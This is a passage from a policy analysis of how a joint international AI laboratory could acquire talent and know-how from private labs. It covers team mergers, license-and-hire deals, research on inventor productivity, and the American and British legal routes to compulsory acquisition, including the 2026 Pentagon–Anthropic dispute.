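Several well-known people left around the time of the merger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Brain, resigned in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind most large language models), left that summer and complained of bureaucracy. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to co-found Mistral. All three had other reasons to go, and Google was already losing researchers to start-ups, so these cases don't show that the merger drove people out.

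The results since the merger have been mixed. Two and a half years after it, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that Gemini 3 had won immediate praise for reasoning and coding, and that investors no longer thought Google was losing. CTech reports that Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Gemini again, and that by August 2026 Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months after disappointing internal tests.

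On 5 August 2026 Google replaced the merged lab's leadership. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to Kavukcuoglu, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). Dean left to found a company and took with him Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, two of Google's most senior engineers, and Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead Gemini. Vinyals had come from DeepMind and the other three from Google. The merged lab had kept its senior people for a little over three years, long enough to produce several generations of models. A planner might consider that a success, though the lab then lost four people at once who knew how to work together.

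### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

Since 2024, large companies have taken over AI teams without buying the start-ups that employed them. They hire the people they want and pay the start-up for a license to its technology. The start-up continues to exist, often without the people who built its models.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the best documented, because Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated it. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan had set up Inflection in 2022 with the investor Reid Hoffman, and it trained its own models for a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's staff. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists what came with them:

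- job offers that brought over almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan;
- a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property;
- a paid waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection;
- a promise that some of the departed staff would help Inflection for a transition period.

The CMA blacked out the sums, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million.

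Inflection still owned all its code, models and product, but it needed help from its former engineers to keep them going. The CMA thought intellectual property in this field was unlikely to keep its value unless a team with the right expertise kept developing it.

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited some individuals. It said that each had decided separately to resign, that a few staff had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that the license was there so that nobody could sue the recruits for using what they knew. The CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had acquired a group with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start immediately, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of people on the open market. The CMA concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count as a merger even if no other assets changed hands,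 but it cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor to matter.

The CMA's reasoning supports moving teams whole, but the CMA was deciding a legal question about what Microsoft had bought and didn't measure how well the team performed afterward. The team's progress was slower than that reasoning would predict. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* announced MAI-1-preview, the division's first foundation model trained end to end, in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. The model was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that it placed 13th in early rankings on LMArena, where users compare models. Inflection had claimed in March 2024 that its latest model came close to GPT-4.

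Microsoft had also assigned the team to improve its Copilot assistant. The team was further limited by Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies revised it in October 2025. Some months later, The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* reported Suleyman's view that frontier-class language models were another year or two away. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model. Suleyman wrote that his team had built every part of the system itself and that testers preferred the model to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's blind comparisons, though an outside test would be better evidence.

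Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a license and hired the startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees. Both founders had worked at Google until 2021. Within months Shazeer was helping to lead Gemini, Google's main AI project. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him and Dean as two of its three leaders. Shazeer had spent most of his career at Google and already knew its tools and many of its people, an advantage that few recruits to a new laboratory would have. Character.AI, without its model researchers, stopped training its own large models.

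Windsurf's staff ended up at two different companies. Windsurf made a coding tool, and OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but that deal lapsed in July 2025. Google immediately paid a reported $2.4 billion for a license to the technology and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder and some of the researchers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and most of the staff. In November 2025, four months after Mohan arrived, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool from his group. That was very quick, but the group was making the same sort of product as before, had rights to the old technology, and used a model supplied by Google.

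A joint laboratory could copy the structure of these deals. It would need the license and the waiver as well as the people, or the old employer could accuse the engineers of stealing trade secrets. The price would be a problem, since Google's two deals cost about $5 billion in total and brought in a few dozen people. The companies were also willing to sell, because Inflection was struggling to compete and Windsurf had just lost its buyer. OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have no such reason to accept.

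### Meta builds a new laboratory

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, and people accused the company of training them on the test questions. Fortune (2026) reports that a former Meta executive denied this. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some for very large sums.

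The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) notes that Meta kept the model closed, although it had built its reputation on open ones. According to Arab News' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), the company said that in nine months the lab had "rebuilt our AI stack from the ground up." Meta therefore replaced much of its know-how while keeping its buildings, chips and money.

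Meta also claims that Muse Spark matches Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, a new team raised Meta's efficiency in nine months by as much as OpenAI's whole estimated advantage over small developers. But the claim is Meta's own, and Llama 4 was a weak model to compare with. The whole field also improved in the year between the two models, and the old team might have achieved part of the gain by reading other labs' papers.

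Fortune reported that existing staff "felt whiplashed" as Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the team. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organization but spared the newest group. It also kept a second AI engineering unit under another executive, Maher Saba, which many observers saw as a hedge in case the new lab failed. A government could hardly treat a private lab's staff this way just after persuading them to join.

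### Time to a competitive model

The time from forming a team to releasing a competitive model roughly indicates how long rebuilding takes. The table also includes xAI, Elon Musk's company, which started in July 2023 with a dozen people from several labs and no existing code.

| Organization | How it got its team | First general model | First model near the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Merged two groups in one company | Gemini 1.0, after 7½ months | The same model |
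| xAI | Hired individuals | Grok-1, after 4 months | Grok 3, after 19 months |
| Microsoft AI | Hired nearly all of one start-up | MAI-1-preview, after 17 months | MAI-Thinking-1, after 26 months, but only for its size |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Hired individuals and bought into a data company | Muse Spark, after 9 months | The same model, by Meta's account |

On this evidence, moving a team intact didn't make rebuilding faster. The slowest case was the one where nearly the whole team moved, and people recruited individually did well at both xAI and Meta. But the four cases involved different working conditions, so the comparison is weak.

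The labs differed most in compute. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 processors, while xAI had built a cluster of at least 100,000 of the same type before it trained Grok 3. Inflection's engineers might have done as well as xAI's with the same hardware and no restrictive contract. Money matters for recruiting as well as for chips. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called Meta's reorganization a "multibillion-dollar overhaul," which few employers could afford to repeat.

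Release dates are also an unreliable measure of progress, because a company may hold back a good model or publish a poor one to show progress. Each of these organizations benefited from what its recruits had learned elsewhere, and later ones could read more published research than earlier ones. The table also leaves out groups that spent a great deal and never released anything. A planner can conclude from it that nine months to two years is a plausible range for a very rich company that recruits well. A joint laboratory with public salaries and a committee of governments should expect to be slower.

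### What happens to inventors after an acquisition

Studies of older industries give better evidence on whether to integrate a team, because they cover many acquisitions. Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, followed the patents of nearly 4,000 inventors at pharmaceutical companies that had been acquired. The inventors' output generally fell when the buyer absorbed their company instead of letting it run itself. It fell most for those who had lost the most standing in the combined company and were no longer at the center of its work.

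The finding about standing is the most relevant to a joint laboratory. When two teams merge, they can keep only one codebase and one training recipe, so the people who built the others become experts in something nobody uses any more, though they may be just as able as before. In an international laboratory, staff might also lose standing because governments share out the senior posts by nationality, which could put an engineer who had run a training team under somebody with less experience.

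Patents are an imperfect measure, because a buyer may cancel a project for good reasons or file fewer patents on the same amount of work. Buyers also don't choose at random which companies to absorb. They may be quicker to absorb one that was already struggling, in which case some of the fall in patents would have happened anyway.

*Organizing for Innovation* (Puranam, Singh and Zollo, 2006) examined how integration affected the chance of launching new products when large companies bought small technology firms. Integration reduced that chance immediately after the purchase, and also for firms that had not yet launched a product of their own. Both effects faded as the firm's technology matured. The paper attributes this to a trade-off in which the buyer has to coordinate the new team's work with its own in order to sell it, but the team needs some autonomy to keep inventing.

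Puranam and Srikanth (2007) found in *What They Know vs. What They Do* that integration helped the buyer use what the acquired firm already knew, but made it harder for that firm to keep producing new things itself. Buyers with more acquisition experience reduced the damage.

If a joint laboratory mostly wants a private lab's current recipe, it should put the engineers in mixed teams with its own staff at once to spread it. If it wants the next three models, it should leave the team alone. Recipes age quickly, so the next models will usually matter more, and integration harms the work on them. DeepMind may be an example of the benefits of independence. While Google let it run independently, it built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google ended the arrangement when it needed one product quickly.

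### Does performance move with a person or with a team?

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, studied stock analysts at investment banks, whose skills seem as portable as anyone's. They tracked 1,052 analysts from 1988 to 1996, all ranked among the best by *Institutional Investor* magazine, and compared those who changed banks with those who stayed.

The stars who moved did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. An earlier article by Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, put the average drop at about 20%. It depended heavily on the move:

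| How the analyst moved | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| Alone | Among the largest declines |
| With colleagues from the old team | No significant decline |
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| To a bank of about equal capabilities | A decline for two years |
| To a stronger bank | No significant decline |

For AI, the fourth row may be the most worrying, since even a move to an equally good employer set people back for two years, and a new joint laboratory would start out weaker than the private labs. Moving people in groups, as in the second row, could avoid this, and some researchers already move this way. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three computer-vision researchers, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in late 2024 and moved together to Meta about half a year later.

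The magazine based its rankings on the votes of fund managers, who hear about an analyst partly through the bank's sales staff. An analyst who moved to a bank with fewer salespeople could therefore slip in the rankings while doing equally good research. Also, analysts who moved with colleagues were presumably those whose colleagues thought the move was a good idea, which may explain some of the protection.

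*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital, measuring their performance by patient survival. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved with the number of operations he had recently done there, but not with the number he had done elsewhere. Since the same surgeon operated in both places, part of his performance must have depended on familiarity with a particular team and its equipment.

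*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) isolates the value of a partnership more cleanly than studies of people who chose to leave. It uses tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 to compare the co-inventors of people who died early with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. A death has nothing to do with whether the team was about to succeed, so the comparison removes much of the doubt about cause and effect in those other studies.

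Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mostly from close-knit teams, whose members had learned to work together over time. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that disruption to the employer was not the main cause.

A 15% fall is much smaller than the tenfold differences in efficiency between AI developers, but these inventors had lost only one collaborator and kept their jobs, employers and other colleagues. If a transfer scattered a team of 50, each member would lose nearly all of their partnerships at once. The combined loss might be much larger than 15%, or it might be smaller, because an engineer can find new partners when everyone around her is looking too. Nobody has measured this for AI teams.

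*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, but it provides little evidence of what those workers can do when they arrive. It uses a database of about 535 million employment records and identifies AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions.

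The top tenth of companies by hiring took 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new ones. But only about 73% of the companies at the center of the American network in one year were still there the next, compared with about 91% for other kinds of workers. If that pattern holds, a newcomer such as a joint laboratory could reach the center.

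The same study tested whether a company gains from its place in the network, using a score that is higher when recruits come from companies that are themselves sought after. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with about 2.3% more market value the following year, after allowing for the size of the AI workforce. Companies whose position improved sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies without such an improvement. The link with profits was too weak to be sure of.

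This fits the idea that where recruits learned their skills matters as well as how many there are. Share prices are a poor measure of know-how, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company with good prospects may attract both investors and engineers. The data also leave out the private labs most relevant here, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were not publicly listed, and the records end around when ChatGPT appeared. They also count people individually, so they don't distinguish ten colleagues who left together from ten strangers.

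### Integrate fast or leave the teams alone?

A joint laboratory that absorbed two private labs would have strong reasons to combine them quickly. Chips are scarce, and two projects would have to split them. The governments paying for the laboratory would want one program they could understand and oversee. Delay would also make the merger politically harder, since each team would use the time to defend its own project. Google combined its two main AI labs after ChatGPT alarmed its leaders, and had a joint model within eight months of the merger.

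Most of the research on inventors suggests the opposite, at least for the first year or two. Luck may also weaken the case for pooling chips. Suppose that the 41-fold spread Mertens and colleagues found within companies follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and is pure chance. A laboratory that ran two independent projects and kept the better model could then expect it to be about 2.3 times as efficient as a typical one. Pooling the chips would give a single project twice the compute, so the two policies come out about equal.

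The assumption of pure chance overstates the case for separate teams. Companies produce some of the spread on purpose, and a single team can try out many ideas at small scale before it commits its chips. If luck matters less, pooling is better on compute alone. But two teams can also check each other's results, and a laboratory with a legal monopoly would have no outside competitor to do that.

A compromise would be to start by integrating only the parts that don't affect how engineers train models. The teams could share security, payroll and a set of tests from the first day. Each team would keep its own code, leader and chips for one more generation of models. The laboratory would then compare the two teams' models on the shared tests, pick the codebase for the next run, and move the other team over in groups that already work together. Some engineers from the team that moves should get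 senior posts on the new project, because the pharmaceutical study suggests that their work, rather than the other team's, would suffer.

It would divide compute for roughly a year, and the losing team might reject the result or leave. A team that expects to lose also has reason to blame the tests. The laboratory should therefore set the date and the tests before the merger, while both private labs still have bargaining power. If a race with an outside rival made a year too long, the governments would do better to take over one whole lab and license what they need from the other.

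## What a government can take by law

If a private lab's owners won't sell, a government can take the company by law, and in most democracies it has to pay for it. A statute can transfer shares, buildings and files overnight, but it can't make the engineers work for the new owner, and any know-how they haven't written down stays with them.

| What the government wants | Route under American law | The catch |
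|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | An act of Congress, with compensation | The company's debts and contracts come too |
| Land and buildings | Condemnation under existing federal law | An AI lab's offices are worth little on their own |
| Chips | An act of Congress, or a priority order for new ones | Cloud companies own many of the chips that labs use |
| Patents and copyrights | The government may use them, and the owner can only sue for money | This covers use by or for the United States, which may not include an international body |
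| Trade secrets | An act of Congress, with compensation | Somebody has to explain them |
| Engineers' work | None, short of a military draft | They can resign |

### Seizing a company in the United States

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation." Courts read "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the city expected the public to benefit. A laboratory run by several governments would probably pass the same test.

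Compensation normally means market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A government that takes only a building doesn't usually owe anything for the business the owner loses. But in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), where the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry during World War II, the US Supreme Court ruled that the government also owed the owner for lost customers. A government that took a private lab as a working business would therefore owe for nearly everything that makes it valuable.

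A US president can't take private property on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes.

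Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its wishes. One law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it fits an AI company poorly. A lasting transfer to a joint laboratory would need a new act of Congress.

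### Trade secrets as property

A private lab's training recipe is a trade secret, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main American case on whether the government can take one. Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The law let the agency use that data when it considered other companies' applications, and publish some of it.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property protected by the Fifth Amendment. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so using or publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The government owed nothing for data submitted after 1978, because the law by then openly allowed sharing. The Court also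 refused to block disclosure in advance, because Monsanto could sue for payment afterward.

If Congress passed the necessary law, a joint laboratory could get the recipe before the compensation was settled. A government could also try to avoid paying by requiring every lab to file its recipes in return for a permit to operate, under a law stating that the government would share them. This might not work. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply the Monsanto reasoning to raisin growers, partly because Monsanto had been selling hazardous substances. AI companies would argue that they are more like the raisin growers, but companies that have warned the public how dangerous AI could be would find that harder to argue.

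### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president considerable power over companies, but not ownership of them. Originally, the act also let the government requisition equipment and materials. Truman's lawyers decided against using that power in 1952 because they thought it too slow, and Congress let it lapse the next year.

The president can still demand information about an industry, pay to expand production, and make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Joe Biden used the first of these powers in 2023 to make companies report on their largest training runs, and Donald Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor.

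The power to place orders explicitly excludes employment contracts. The Commerce Department's rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or that it makes only for its own use and has never sold. An order could therefore cover access to a private lab's models, which the lab sells, but the lab could refuse an order for its training code, which it doesn't sell. A president could rewrite the rules, but the courts might not agree that the act allows such an order.

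### Why nobody can requisition an engineer

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice made it a crime for a worker to take an advance on wages and then quit. American courts won't order employees to keep working, even if the employees signed a contract promising to stay. At most, courts can award damages or temporarily bar the employee from joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most non-compete clauses, so courts there usually can't impose such a bar. A government that took over a lab could sue engineers for taking its files when they left, but not for leaving.

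The military draft is the exception to the rule that a government cannot force people to work. In 1918 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that conscription was not involuntary servitude, and in May 1946 Truman asked Congress for the power to draft striking railroad workers. The House agreed, but the Senate refused. A government could in theory draft engineers and assign them to a laboratory, but it would struggle to tell whether they were really trying, because the people best able to judge would be other conscripts.

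### Compulsion in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament can nationalize a company with an ordinary act, which it can pass within days. In February 2008 it took three days to pass the law that nationalized the bank Northern Rock. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and that same day gave ministers power to direct how a Chinese-owned company ran its steelworks at Scunthorpe.

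The British government can pay less for what it takes than an American government could. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, but in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state may sometimes pay less than full market value. The case concerned Britain's 1977 nationalisation of shipbuilders and aircraft makers, which based compensation on the companies' value in the six months to February 1974. When Britain nationalised Northern Rock, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. He decided the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders challenged the compensation terms in court and lost.

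English courts have been reluctant to treat confidential information as property, but Parliament could pass an act that expressly covers the company's secret records. Staff are in a slightly different position from those in America. When a British business changes owner, its employees' contracts normally move to the new owner on the same terms. An employee can refuse to transfer, but the job then ends. A 1992 law forbids courts to make anyone work by injunction. Britain did direct people into essential jobs during the Second World War, and the European Convention on Human Rights still allows compulsory service in an emergency that threatens the community.

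The bigger problem for Britain is that DeepMind's parent company is American. The British government could take the British subsidiary, its offices and its employment contracts, but Google probably holds much of the code, weights and chips abroad. American courts generally accept a foreign government's seizure of property inside its own borders, but not outside them. In 1972 an American appeals court refused to let Cuba's confiscation of a drinks company extend to the company's trademark in the United States. Britain might therefore get the offices and researchers without access to the systems they work on.

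### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, an AI developer. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the contracts to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift the restrictions on its services. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the services without them. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down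 on AI safeguards* (2026) reported a more demanding version of the second threat, in which the company would have to tailor its model to the military's needs.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and he thinks the act's ambiguities help both sides. An order for the existing model on its usual terms would be an ordinary use of the act, but an order for the model without the company's restrictions would be harder to justify. A retrained model would be a new product. A court might order the company to make one, but it couldn't order any particular engineer to help.

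The restrictions were only contractual. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used its model. The military could already run Claude however it liked if it was willing to break the contract. It needed Anthropic's cooperation mainly for later versions. A joint laboratory that seized a set of weights would likewise need the developer's cooperation mainly for later versions.

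Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the act. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, had warned against using the act this way. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that doing so would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" in favor of the act.

The courts have since split over the label. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. It noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he treated it as a threat. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a law with a broader definition of risk (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From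 DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither ruling settles what the government can compel under the Defense Production Act.

The act came up again that month. The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete’s Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to press the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Pentagon denied having the discussions. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the law, told the Post that the act did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts for that purpose.

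The federal government has other ways to gain control of a company. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). The government has also acquired stakes in 40 companies, which *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes as bids for control with no exit strategy. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely bases don't hold up.

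### What a private lab would cost

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion when Hegseth made his threat, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), and at $965 billion about three months later, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17.

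Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price. The two figures can't be based on the same number of shares, and the larger one may include stock promised to employees. Even at the lower valuation, a government that waited from February to November would have had to pay about $890 billion more for the company.

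That $1.27 trillion would pay for about 450 leading training runs at the cost estimated in the Oxford memo. If governments paid in bonds at 4% interest, they would owe about $51 billion a year in interest. If the founding members of MacAskill's plan split the bill in proportion to their votes, the United States would pay $660 billion and the other eight would pay an average of $76 billion each. That average is more than a quarter of New Zealand's annual output, so the smaller members would have to pay less and accept fewer votes.

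The buyer would also inherit the company's commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, so one month would cost more than twice EFAI's funding for its whole first phase. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, though some of that loss may be accounting charges and not cash. Taking only the code and weights would avoid these contracts, but the laboratory would have to find its own chips.

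Some people would rather not compensate the owners. The subtitle of Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) proposes giving them "$20 and bus fare." The Fifth Amendment rules that out in the United States, and Britain's treatment of Northern Rock would be hard to repeat with a company that doesn't need government support to survive.

A government could lower the price more subtly by banning private training before the purchase, as in the MAGIC plan. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. A court might still treat the ban and the purchase as one scheme and award what the property was worth before the ban. The ban would also wipe out the value of the engineers' stock just when the laboratory was trying to recruit them.

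Governments could instead give the old shareholders shares in the joint laboratory. This would need little cash, and employees who moved could exchange their unvested stock for laboratory shares that vest on the same dates. But the laboratory would then have private owners who expected a profit, and its member governments would have to decide how much say to give them.

### Which state would do the taking

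An international body has no power to take property, so a state would have to take the company first. For most of the leading labs, that would be the United States. Congress would pass a law, the government would acquire the shares, and the joint laboratory would receive them under a treaty. The treaty couldn't remove the owners' right to compensation, because treaties don't override the Bill of Rights.

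Between the second and third steps, the United States would own the company, and a new president or Congress might decide to keep it. The other members could ask for the taking and the handover to happen on the same day, with a third party holding their money until then. They could also insist that the law name the joint laboratory as the buyer. Neither measure would stop a later Congress from taking the company back if its offices and chips were still in the United States.

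### Bostrom's argument against the threat of seizure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks governments should make such seizures harder. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under government rules, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. He argues that AI companies may be more exposed to seizure than weapons makers because they could make enormous profits, employ few people and take the blame for lost jobs. Foreign investors who expect a seizure won't trust their shares, and rival states that can't share in the gains have more reason to race or commit sabotage.

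Bostrom would have American leaders promise not to nationalize the company developing AGI or tax it punitively, preferably in laws and treaties. The company could hold some intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and spread its data centers over several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centers would stop unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. Wide ownership would give rich and powerful people a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. Bostrom argues that these rights are older and better tested than any institution that governments might invent for AGI.

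His case is strongest against nationalization by one country. He estimates that the project's Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality, where 1 means one person owns everything) would be about 0.96 if Americans alone owned it in equal shares, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. But the same calculation gives about 0.91 for a joint laboratory owned equally by the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries, who make up about 9% of the world's population, so global share ownership loses its advantage over that kind of project.

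Bostrom objects to a joint laboratory on other grounds. It would need huge public funding, take a long time to set up, and have trouble keeping secrets with staff from many countries. He concedes that great powers might find it more acceptable than an American company.

His own plan also allows compulsion. In the single-company version, he suggests that the government could refuse licenses to competitors or force a merger. This would protect the favored company's investors but expose other companies' investors to much the same treatment he wants governments to renounce. Storing model weights offshore and letting foreign parties hold shutdown keys would also give thieves more places to attack.

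### Does the threat drive people and money away?

If investors and engineers leave a company because they expect a seizure, the company will be worth less than the government planned for when it takes over. For investors, the effect depends on how likely they think a seizure is and how much they expect to be paid. If they think there is a 10% chance that the government will take Anthropic and pay half its value, the company loses 5% of its value today, or about $64 billion. If they expect full compensation, the loss is close to zero.

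Anthropic's experience is consistent with a small effect. It raised $65 billion within about three months of Hegseth's threat, and its November listing brought in another $81.3 billion even though the appeals court had recently ruled against the company. But this is weak evidence about seizure, because Hegseth threatened to control how the military used Claude, not to take ownership, and he didn't follow through. Anthropic's valuation might also have risen faster without the dispute.

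Anthropic lists the danger in its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning about "disproportionate regulatory action," and Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that the risks include visa decisions that could affect employees. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't sue later, so the list is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these risks are.

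Staff may react more strongly than investors. A fund can spread its money over many companies, while an engineer may have most of her wealth in one employer's unvested stock and can get another job in weeks. She may also object to working for the government that took her company, whatever it pays. Nobody seems to have published a count of people who left Anthropic because of the dispute, so the claim is plausible but untested for staff, the group that matters most.

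A long warning gives people more time to leave. Britain's shipbuilders expected nationalization for about three years, while Northern Rock's shareholders had only days of warning. A government that plans to take a lab should therefore prepare its law and its offer to staff in private, then act quickly, though a treaty among nine countries would be hard to keep secret.

### The case for compulsion

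The best argument for compulsion is that without it, one owner can block everyone else. If a joint laboratory needs a monopoly to slow down safely, a single large company can defeat that purpose by refusing to join. It could also wait until the others had agreed and then demand a far higher price. Bargaining does not reliably solve this, as the WHO found when Moderna refused to help Afrigen.

A government often only needs to show that it could compel a transfer. In 1917, as the United States prepared to enter the First World War, two companies held the main American aircraft patents, and other manufacturers complained that they couldn't build planes without expensive licenses. Congress set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the patents, and the threat led the companies to agree within months to pool them for a modest fee. Historians dispute how much the patents had delayed production. The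 British government used similar pressure when it bought the jet-engine company Power Jets in 1944.

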